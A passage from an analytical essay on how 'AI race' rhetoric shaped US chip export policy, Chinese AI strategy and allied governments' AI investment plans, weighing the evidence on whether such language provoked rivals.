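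The two meanings of the race lead to opposite conclusions about selling advanced chips to China. Each chip sold to a Chinese laboratory helps the other side if the race is to build AGI first, but the sale is a small victory if the race is for customers, and refusing it sends the customer to Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

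Exports also had support outside the administration. Two days before the action plan appeared, *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called for a strategy to promote American AI in poorer countries. Exporting to India or Kenya is compatible with keeping chips from China, but the administration went further.

In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened export controls by requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Nvidia had to write off several billion dollars' worth of inventory. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) uses this loss to illustrate how the controls disrupted the market. In May the administration dropped Biden's diffusion rule. In July, days before it published *Winning the Race*, it told Nvidia that it would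 grant licences for the H20, and in August Trump said that the government would take 15% of the revenue.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved customers in China, in return for a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to judge such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 has several times the computing power of the H20, is more powerful than the chips the United States first banned, and far exceeds the limits the bureau set in October 2022. The United States still said it was winning the race when it allowed these sales, a little over three years after Sullivan's speech.

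Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change partly to American technology companies, which had found that controls on hardware limited their profits and were looking for customers abroad. Until then, security officials had been able to overrule commercial interests. Nvidia had called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". It had always wanted to sell chips to China, and under Sacks's definition of the race, those sales would help America win.

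Much the same race rhetoric accompanied a ban on chip sales and then a decision to allow them, so the rhetoric can't explain either decision without some further belief about what winning means. An article in Lawfare argued that AI has no finish line, partly because knowledge spreads to competitors. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. If there is no finish line, officials are fairly free to define winning in whatever way suits them.

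In a 2026 argument over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, people on both sides again said that their approach was the way to stay ahead of China. Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington privately that Chinese firms were catching up by training on the output of American models, and there was talk of banning open models. On 24 July, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, published a letter against any such ban, titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", as the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) recounts. More than 100 companies signed it, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, but Anthropic did not.

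In September 2026, Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also said that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes both statements from a New York Times report with a headline in which he says that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. His claim about what the winner would gain was almost the same as the one Putin made in his school lesson nine years earlier, but Trump did not repeat Putin's warning against a monopoly.

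### Who promoted the framing

*When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, gives the most detailed account of where the framing came from. They traced how technology companies and their allies used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu's article in Transformer sets out much of the evidence, which comes from testimony, advertisements, lobbying documents, donations and the careers of officials.

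The authors are not neutral, though that doesn't make them wrong. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, so he is partly checking his own prediction. Hashim edits Transformer, which published the article about his paper. Liu discloses this and says that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation appears in her story because it paid for some of the research centres that influenced Biden's chip policy.

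Some of those who warned about Chinese competition in AI had a financial interest in the technology or later acquired one. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a Defense Department deal worth $249 million in 2022. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended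 on beating China to AGI. He then started a fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres, which Liu says has grown to more than $1.5 billion.

Others used the race framing to argue against regulation. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data in 2018, he warned that limits on technologies like face recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies. In August 2026 he was still calling for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their minds when he brings up China. But this is his own account of how persuasive he is, and officials may agree with a rich investor to his face and do something else afterwards.

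The companies and their allies also disagreed with one another. One group, which included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several think tanks, thought that powerful AI was close and wanted to keep chips from China. Nvidia and many of the investors around Trump wanted fewer restrictions. Both groups had learned to present their policies as ways to win the race. Elections helped decide which policy the government adopted, and the first group mostly got its way under Biden and the second under Trump.

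Liu's examples show what the speakers wanted and that some of them got it, but not that the framing was the reason. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but AI also became far more useful in those years. The examples also came from a search for cases in which companies invoked China, which was less likely to turn up the times when this failed. Nvidia's appeals to American leadership, for example, did not prevent the rules of 2022 and 2023. At an event that became Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, one speaker said that competition with China doesn't drive most US policy, and that people in Washington dwell on the race because it is simple.

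### Counting race language

Quotations can't show how common the race framing was, because anyone who looks for the phrase will find it. CSET tried to measure this in *Mainframes*, its 2020 study of how people describe AI, by sorting more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number that framed AI development as a competition grew, but the total number of articles about AI grew faster, so the share using that framing fell.

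This affects how to interpret the search results that Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding collected in 2018. The phrase "AI arms race" did become far more common, but partly because people were writing more about AI of every kind. In the years when scholars were issuing their warnings, race language appeared more often but made up a shrinking share of what people read about AI. CSET's figures cover the press, not the government, and end before the controls, ChatGPT and *Winning the Race*.

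The available evidence for later years is mostly impressions and single documents. *US-China AI Race*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes the rhetoric as having grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an increasingly institutionalised position. The institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the rhetoric a critical asset for American AI firms. Liu counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's comments to the government on the planned action plan, with at least one in every policy proposal. Such comments describe what companies asked for, and a firm's lobbyists would naturally repeat whatever they thought officials wanted to hear.

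In the US government's formal documents, the policy that most resembled racing came before the slogan. Trump's 2019 order doesn't contain the word "race". The NSCAI chairs' letter uses the word once, in the passage about working with partners, and neither Sullivan's speech nor the announcement of the export controls contains it. It didn't appear in the title and first sentence of the national strategy until July 2025. By then the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips for almost three years and was about to loosen the restrictions. Officials did talk about a race in speeches before 2022, as Esper had in 2019.

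## How China described the contest and responded

The nearest Chinese counterpart to *Winning the Race* is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published eight years earlier, on 20 July 2017. Its opening paragraph includes building "China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI" among the plan's purposes. Officials completed the text on 8 July, almost eight weeks before Putin's school lesson, according to *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a translation project now at Stanford University.

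The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said the major developed countries were already treating it as a strategy for competitiveness and security. It set targets for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

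These are mostly the aims of an innovation race, although the plan also has a military side. China wanted to lead, but it gave itself thirteen years to catch up and overtake, so it presumably didn't think that whichever country got there first would shut everyone else out. The State Council admitted that China trailed in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also hoped that AI would help with an ageing population, pollution and slower growth, problems that China would have had even without a foreign rival.

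The translators disagreed about how to read the plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, Rogier Creemers wrote that it was "not a moonshot" and compared it to a list for Santa, with little about how to achieve anything except by spending money. He thought it was wrong to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, because its drafters were mainly worried about problems at home. Elsa Kania, who objected the next year that "arms race" was too narrow a term, put more emphasis on rivalry. She wrote that China's leaders saw AI innovation as a core part of international competition and expected the armed forces to draw on civilian advances. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw a more modest motive in the plan, which tied AI to nearly all the other programmes of the Ministry of Science and Technology at a time when the ministry was losing influence.

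In 2017, alarm about AI spread mostly from Beijing to Washington. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to the publication of the State Council's plan that year, which technology companies and defence circles noticed at once. The State Council had justified the plan by pointing to what other countries were doing, so each government could say it was responding to the other. Both considered AI important independently of Putin's remarks.

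### Chinese readers of American warnings

Gregory Allen, who wrote the 2017 article "Putin and Musk are right", made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, company executives and the heads of military research organisations. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019), he concluded that Chinese government organisations routinely translated, circulated and analysed what the US government and American think tanks wrote about AI, and that Chinese official reports often cited it. So American talk of a race did reach the officials in Beijing whom it might provoke.

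Some of them also spoke of a race. A major Tsinghua University study, which Xue Lan presented at a Beijing conference in July 2018, described China as being in "a race of 'two giants'" with the United States. Xi Jinping preferred to speak of competition. That October he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so top officials, that AI was "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global science and technology, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the state media report.

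Others in China gave much the same warnings as Western scholars. Fu Ying, a senior member of the national legislature's foreign affairs committee, told the July conference that countries should cooperate to prevent AI from becoming a threat. One official told Allen that AI might make governments more willing to attack, because they would risk fewer of their own soldiers. A scholar at a military think tank privately favoured something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and robotics, though he thought it would be uniquely hard because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is difficult to monitor. In September an influential government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, called on Beijing to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries".

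The armed forces still pursued military AI. Early in 2018 the defence ministry set up two centres for research on AI and unmanned systems, and each soon had more than 100 staff. An executive at one of China's largest arms companies told a defence forum that on future battlegrounds "there will be no people fighting". Governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them, so Allen didn't conclude that the Chinese officials who worried about one were lying. He was more suspicious of China's position at the United Nations, where in April 2018 it backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless.

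Chinese officers gave reasons for wanting AI that had little to do with American speeches. Major General Ding Xiangrong said the aim was to "narrow the gap" with the world's most advanced armed forces. After the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, in March 2016, a Chinese military command centre argued that the victory showed what AI could do in planning and commanding operations. Chinese strategists also saw cheap unmanned submarines as a way to threaten American aircraft carriers without building a matching fleet. These reasons fit both Ian Hogarth's explanation, in which governments react to the technology itself, and an ordinary military rivalry in which China was behind.

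### Xi's two study sessions

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025, and Xi spoke at both. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described the second speech as one of the "precious few utterances" on AI that come directly from him. The state news agency reported both speeches in similar official prose, so readers can compare them almost line by line. Between the two sessions, the United States restricted chip sales, ChatGPT was released, and American politicians began describing AI as a contest to be won.

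Much of Xi's message had not changed. In 2018 he wanted China to occupy "the high ground" in critical technologies, and in 2025, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he wanted it to "win superiority in the field of AI". Both times he asked researchers for breakthroughs in basic theory and companies for useful products.

Xi Jinping became more specific about chips. In 2018 he had said that China must keep core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", without naming any. By 2025 he was naming "high-end microchips and foundational software" and calling for a complete system of AI hardware and software under China's own control. The United States had by then spent two and a half years trying to withhold roughly these products from China.

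In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 speech, Triolo called the passage on chips "a direct response" to American policy and to the leadership's fear of falling behind. He thought Xi and his colleagues increasingly believed that the United States meant to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage over China. If he is right, China's top leaders had come to hold the belief that drives an assurance game towards racing. But the report of the speech doesn't mention the United States or AGI, so Triolo was inferring their belief from the circumstances.

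Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. Xi didn't bring up large language models, AGI or superintelligence, and the professor who lectured the Politburo was an older specialist in computer vision. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China believed it could win its competition with the United States by getting more people and companies to use AI. These views are compatible with Triolo's account of the chip passage, because China could keep its old goal and still decide it needed another way to reach it once it could no longer count on American chips.

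In 2025 Xi also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, who work with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, thought Xi had drawn more attention to existing policy without changing its direction. Xi combined a call for superiority with an unusually long passage on safety. Ten weeks earlier, JD Vance had told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

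### Cooperation and AI Plus

The two governments' public statements differed most in July 2025. Three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In a plan for global AI governance released the same day, his government called for the United Nations to have a central role and promised to help poorer countries.

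China had good competitive reasons to talk this way. It couldn't buy the best American chips, so it stood to gain a lot if other countries adopted its models and technical standards, and offering to share was a good way to attract those countries. Li can't have prepared the conference and the governance plan in three days, so they were hardly a response to Washington's document. The 2017 plan had already promised deeper international cooperation on rules for AI. Xi had told the Politburo in April that AI could be "an international public good", and the State Council repeated the phrase in August in AI Plus, its national programme for spreading AI through industry and services.

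The targets in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) are mainly for the use of AI. The State Council wants the adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It lists uses from crop breeding and factory design to care for the elderly. A country can meet these targets without outperforming another, and other countries could meet them too.

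The text also has a more competitive side. The State Council wants China to be first to integrate AI broadly into six fields, including science, industry and government. It supports breakthroughs in AI chips and in very large computing clusters, which would be useful for serving millions of ordinary customers and training the most powerful models. It also wants AI to help in "maintaining and shaping national security".

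Li had introduced the phrase "AI Plus" in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024, ten months before Trump returned to office. So the programme can't have begun as a reply to *Winning the Race*, although its details came out five weeks after that document.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Most of the specialists who spoke to Transformer in 2026 thought that China wanted to lead the world in AI but was not racing to AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that the party had long asked what a technology could do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. He thought AI Plus continued Chinese leaders' thinking about AI from six years earlier. In the *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning body had compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which mattered because people everywhere used them. The government had also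 made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would probably need to do.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese developers were "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration", where physical integration means putting AI into robots and other machines. Graham Webster, who helped translate the 2017 plan, thought that Americans told a heroic story about the first laboratory to reach AGI, and that most Chinese discussion lacked this "epic, messianic narrative". Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American method of adding ever more computing power to language models. Zhu Songchun, who heads a general AI institute in Beijing, believes that real AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

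However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Alibaba and Meta as established technology companies explicitly aiming at superintelligence, and cites the Alibaba chief executive's statement that AGI was now the company's primary objective. In October 2025 NBC News ran a report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence" and added that some Americans had noticed.

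Transformer argues that Chinese companies' funding doesn't match these ambitions. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison oversimplifies the gap, because Zhipu is a start-up, while Alibaba can fund research from its very large business. Still, American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and no Chinese company was close to that.

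The government hasn't ruled AGI out either. The Politburo called for attention to it in April 2023, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads the cautious verb as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to any one approach. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean a model that can serve a bank and a hospital equally well, while an American reader may picture a machine more capable than any person. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, expected Beijing to promote whatever ended up being called AGI as long as it was economically useful and reasonably safe.

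These statements could also hide a secret project, since public plans are weak evidence about one. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov inferred from the silence in physics journals that the Americans were working on a bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says only that China isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first "at any rate in public", but it also points out that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A secret AGI project on the American scale would also need enormous data centres, many chips and a lot of electricity, all of which are harder to hide than a research paper.

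The disagreement matters less to someone who fears a decisive strategic advantage. An American official who thinks that a few months' lead could decide everything will worry about a close follower almost as much as about a declared racer. Dan Wang, who writes an annual letter about China, judged at the end of 2025 that Chinese laboratories were behind the American ones, but not by years, and were "doggedly in pursuit". The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes him at length. Wang doubts that the first superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, because China would probably follow soon after, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb.

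Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones. China does have strong industries, plenty of specialised data and many mid-level engineers, so it makes sense to spread AI through the economy. If scarcity is the main reason China prefers this approach, American export controls may have helped keep it out of a race to AGI, and it might join one when it gets more chips. However, the State Council was already concentrating on applications in 2017, five years before the controls. But nobody then had a language model that looked like a path to AGI, so the 2017 plan can't show what Beijing would have chosen in 2023 with unlimited chips.

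### The response to export controls

China's chip policy is the best test of whether American actions changed Beijing's course. It began well before any AI race. A national investment fund for the chip industry dates from 2014. Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy published the following year, also aimed to reduce dependence on foreign technology, CNAS notes. In April 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts for violating a settlement over sanctions on Iran and North Korea. The ban lasted only about three months, but ZTE nearly collapsed. Xi made his remark about core technologies in Chinese hands that October. So Beijing had wanted its own chips for years, and had seen what an American ban could do, before Washington restricted AI chips in October 2022.

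The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group generally wary of the Communist Party, says in its briefing *Strategic Snapshot* that Beijing has sped up its drive for self-reliance in chips over the past decade, especially since the American controls. In May 2024 the national chip fund raised a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two rounds together. A year later, Xi called for a complete Chinese system of hardware and software.

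As with the Soviet missile programme after Cuba, American conduct seems to have affected the size and timing of China's chip effort, which was already under way. It is uncertain how much of the increase came from the export controls. The spread of AI after ChatGPT would have made chips more valuable to China even if Nvidia had been free to sell them there. But it would not have given Chinese companies the same reason to buy inferior domestic chips, and getting companies to buy them is the hardest part of building a chip industry.

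Export controls are also better evidence of a rival's intentions than a speech, which requires no sacrifice. A government that imposes them stops its own companies from selling billions of dollars' worth of chips. In the terms of the assurance game, a country that was racing was probably many times more likely to do this than one that wasn't.

Although China responded mainly to the US chip controls themselves, the language that accompanied them may have made its response stronger. The stated grounds, Chinese weapons programmes and human rights abuses, might have suggested a limited purpose, but Commerce officials had also cited Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead. A Chinese analyst who read both would have had good reason to expect further restrictions whatever China did with the chips.

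Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's "escalatory response" as snowballing, and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Its account of chips is well supported, but that doesn't show that China is now racing to AGI, because a country that has lost its supplier needs new factories whether it wants to build a superintelligence or automate a port. American officials feared that China would reach AGI first, and the clearest effect of their policy was to make China more determined to produce its own chips.

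### The response to American words

The most direct testimony about the effect of American race language comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America. (She is not David Sacks, Trump's adviser.) She was in Shanghai for the AI conference in July 2025 when the White House released *Winning the Race*. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting brought up the document's first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

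American arms-race rhetoric could weaken the case for AI safety in China. David Sacks had attacked Biden's safety order for holding back American companies when China might not restrain its own. A Chinese official who dislikes regulation can make the same argument about America, and since July 2025 has been able to quote the first sentence of America's national AI strategy as evidence. Chinese advocates of safety would then find it harder to reply that America was being careful too.

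But this remark comes from a single unnamed person and reached the public through Samm Sacks and then a journalist, both critical of the race framing. A Chinese participant at an international meeting might also have had reasons to tell an American guest that her government was the problem. The participant described an argument inside China becoming harder, and Sacks doesn't report that anyone dropped a safety rule or sped up a programme.

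When the State Council set out AI Plus a month later, it still promised work on AI laws, codes of ethics and security assessments, which doesn't suggest that the advocates of guardrails had lost. But the drafting may have been too far along for the American plan to affect these passages, so they aren't strong evidence that the participant was wrong. Better evidence that the participant was right would be a Chinese safety rule that officials weakened or delayed after July 2025 while citing the United States.

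Kwan Yee Ng made a milder complaint from Beijing, that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". She and the participant in Shanghai both take part in the debate about AI safety, as Fu Ying did in 2018. They would likely notice if that debate became harder, but they probably know less about why the planning ministry or the armed forces spend what they do. The people who decide that spending seldom explain it in public, and almost never to foreigners.

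The documents that followed *Winning the Race* show little sign that Beijing changed its goals in response. The Five-Year Plan included a cautious line on general AI, and the government also issued a plan for AI in manufacturing, which CSET has translated. That plan calls for a "secure and reliable supply" and for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models. An interest in secure supply is natural for a country that has had trouble buying chips. A government persuaded by American slogans that it had to reach AGI first would probably not respond with a plan to put existing models into factories.

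## How US allies took up the race language

By early 2025, the leaders of several American allies were also calling AI a race. They mostly meant an innovation race, and the United States was often one of the countries they wanted to catch. The security dilemma can't explain why they talked this way, because Britain and France don't fear an attack from the United States or from each other.

### Britain as "maker" or "taker"

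Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, called AI "the global race of our lives". The British prime minister said on 13 January that some countries would make AI breakthroughs and export them while others would buy them, and asked whether Britain would be an "AI maker or AI taker". The benefits he cited were jobs, investment and better public services. He also asked whether Britain's open values or those of "other countries" would shape the technology, which sounds like the American case against China, but he named no rival.

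In his foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, warned that Britain risked falling behind advances made in "the USA and China". The technology investor Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan, recommended expanding public computing power for AI at least twentyfold by 2030, creating "AI Growth Zones" where data centres could get power and planning permission quickly, and recruiting top researchers from abroad. He also wanted the state to support "national champions" at the frontier of AI. Otherwise, he argued, Britain might see the important decisions about the technology "made entirely outside our borders".

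Clifford called this an asymmetric bet. If AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from the computers and trained people it had paid for, but if progress continued and Britain had done little, it could lose a great deal. The half-convinced depositor in Merton's bank run reasons similarly, but his withdrawal brings the bank closer to failure, whereas a British data centre does France little harm beyond adding to demand for chips and engineers.

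Clifford's most specific comparison on AI rules was with an ally, the EU. He wanted British copyright law on training data to be "at least as competitive as the EU", and wrote that Britain was falling behind. The UK government accepted almost everything in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), and Starmer wrote in its response that "this race is speeding up". But at least on paper, ministers didn't treat the race as a reason to give up regulation. They promised to consult on a law covering the most powerful models and to give the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, a legal footing.

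Starmer can't have taken his wording from *Winning the Race*, which the White House published six months later. He had commissioned Clifford's review within days of taking office in July 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. American politicians had been talking about an AI race for years by then, so he may have picked up the general idea from them, but he also had a British source in David Cameron, who had made the "global race" a slogan for his whole economic policy in 2012. As a model for creating national champions, Clifford chose the agencies that had steered industry in Japan and Singapore in the 1960s.

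The British plan also fits Ian Hogarth's 2018 forecast of states backing national champions. By 2025 he was chairing the AI Safety Institute.

On 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) treated this as a significant change. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted its work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had concentrated on security from the start.

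Later evidence mostly supports them. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute received £240 million in that year's spending review. By June 2026 it was part of the Cabinet Office, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page still described its mission as understanding the risks of advanced AI. Kyle may have chosen the new name partly to please Washington, but he didn't say so, and the only subjects he said the institute would not work on were bias and free speech.

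The UK government's one-year update on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) has forewords by two ministers, neither of which uses the word "race". The spending had continued, with £2 billion for computing power and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies. Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, now wanted Britain to be "the fastest adopting AI country in the G7", a group that includes Britain's allies but not China.

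### Macron's answer to Stargate

France is the clearest case of an ally copying the United States. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. On 9 February, President Emmanuel Macron told French television that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France. Piquard reports in *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés* that Macron called this the French equivalent of Stargate. The comparison works if adjusted for population, since France has about a fifth as many people as the United States and the sum is a little over a fifth of Stargate's.

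The next day Macron opened an international AI summit in Paris, where he contrasted Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with France's plentiful nuclear electricity. "Here, there is no need to drill. It's plug, baby, plug," he said (DW, 2025). He also declared that France was "back in the AI race" and claimed to have found 35 sites ready for data centres (UnHerd, 2025). He was speaking less than three weeks after Stargate was announced, and officials can hardly have found 35 sites in that time, so Stargate probably influenced how Macron presented the money more than whether it came.

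Much of the money was foreign, despite French talk of independence from American technology. The United Arab Emirates promised €30–50 billion and the Canadian investor Brookfield €20 billion. Starmer also wanted to depend less on American technology but needed foreign companies to build what he planned. He announced £14 billion for British data centres, of which £12 billion was to come from the American company Vantage, and his new Sovereign AI unit negotiated a partnership with Anthropic, another American company.

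Macron's reason for joining the race drew little from Washington's arguments. In his closing speech, according to a rough English transcript on Dailymotion, he argued that if only the Americans and Chinese have leading AI companies, Europe may have the best regulations in the world and still "not regulate anything". He was exaggerating, because the European Union already enforces its privacy law against American companies that serve European customers. But a government that depends on a foreign supplier has less freedom to fine or ban it, particularly when the supplier's own government is ready to retaliate.

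He also said Europe would "simplify" its rules because "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world". Of everything American allies said that winter, this remark comes closest to what the early critics of race framing feared, that a government would loosen its rules because others had looser ones. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concluded that competition had replaced safety as European leaders' main focus.

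### The European Commission's different race

von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, took up the race language and changed what it meant. The Commission president said she often heard that Europe was late and that the United States and China were already ahead. She disagreed, because "the AI race is far from over". Europe could lead in putting AI to work in factories and other industries, she argued, and should stop trying to "replicate what others are doing". That is closer to China's AI Plus than to the American idea of reaching AGI first.

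She also promised that European AI would be cooperative and use open-source software. Her model for the biggest new computing centres was CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where scientists from many countries share a particle accelerator. In the same speech she promised to cut red tape and defended the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, on the grounds that it replaced 27 possible sets of national rules with one.

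The speech came with a target of €200 billion in investment. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission said it would add €50 billion. Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025) names Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI company Mistral among more than 60 businesses behind the pledges. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) describes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", its name for the computing centres that would train the largest models. Companies can withdraw a pledge or count money they would have spent anyway, so the €200 billion is what Europe hopes to invest, and new spending could be lower.

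In April 2025 the Commission put these promises into its AI Continent Action Plan, which repeated that the race was far from over. The Commission planned up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It also offered companies help complying with the AI Act.

Europe also had reasons for doing all this that did not depend on talk of winning a race. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, reported to the Commission that Europe was growing more slowly than the United States largely because it had missed out on digital technology. On the day of Starmer's speech, the Biden administration published its short-lived diffusion rule, which put France and Germany among the favoured allies but limited chip sales to other EU members, including Poland, Portugal and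 Austria. European governments had now seen that Washington could decide how many chips an ally could buy.

### Third place in Seoul, catching up in Tokyo

South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. President Yoon Suk Yeol adopted this goal in 2024, and his successor and political opponent, Lee Jae-myung, kept it. Lee told parliament in November 2025 that a country that fell a day behind in the age of AI would end up a generation behind. His 2026 budget roughly tripled government spending on AI, to 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion), and his government had Korean companies compete to build national language models.

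South Korea's goal of coming third makes little sense in a race with a single winner, where third place would be worth no more than tenth. The country in effect concedes the top two places to the United States and China and competes for third with countries such as Britain, France and Japan. In December 2024 it passed one of the first general AI laws outside Europe, which requires developers of high-impact systems to manage their risks. The law took effect in January 2026, while the government was increasing its spending. Nvidia, an American company, agreed in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 AI chips for the Korean effort.

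Japan is worried mainly about how little it uses AI. In a 2025 white paper, its communications ministry reported that about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. In May of that year, parliament passed an AI law that promotes research and use and sets no fines for companies that ignore it. Under the plan that followed in December, Japan aims to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The government had already promised more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) in support for chips and AI by 2030. Because its population is shrinking, Japan would have good reason to automate work even if no other country did.

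International rankings may have encouraged targets like South Korea's. Chatham House, the London think tank, pointed out in 2023 that many governments had made it their policy to rise in indexes of AI "readiness", and that some of these indexes encourage racing. Race language can spread this way without an American speech or a military threat. Chatham House considered the rankings unreliable. One gave equal weight to a country's rate of internet use and to whether its government had published an AI strategy, so a government could raise its ranking by publishing one.

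### Competition without fear

The early warnings were mostly about rivals who hear race talk and prepare for the worst. American allies heard it too, and they feared losing investment, growth and influence over a technology they would have to use anyway. Each country wanted the same companies to set up within its borders. *'Long live AI'* (Landi, 2025) describes Macron urging AI companies to choose France over Britain, the United States or China, four weeks after Starmer had promised them "the best state partner" anywhere in the world.

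*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that early 2025 "fired the starting gun for an international AI investment race", and lists Stargate, a Bank of China programme worth $137 billion, and the French and European pledges. Such a race can happen even between friendly countries, because if one government speeds up planning permission, its neighbours have to do the same or lose the data centre.

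The spread of race language to these countries is therefore weak evidence that such language provokes rivals. Politicians readily borrow the phrase, and Macron also borrowed the comparison with an American project, but most of the policies had local causes that are easy to identify. Because British, French and Korean leaders all use the phrase, a Chinese analyst can infer less from it about American intentions.

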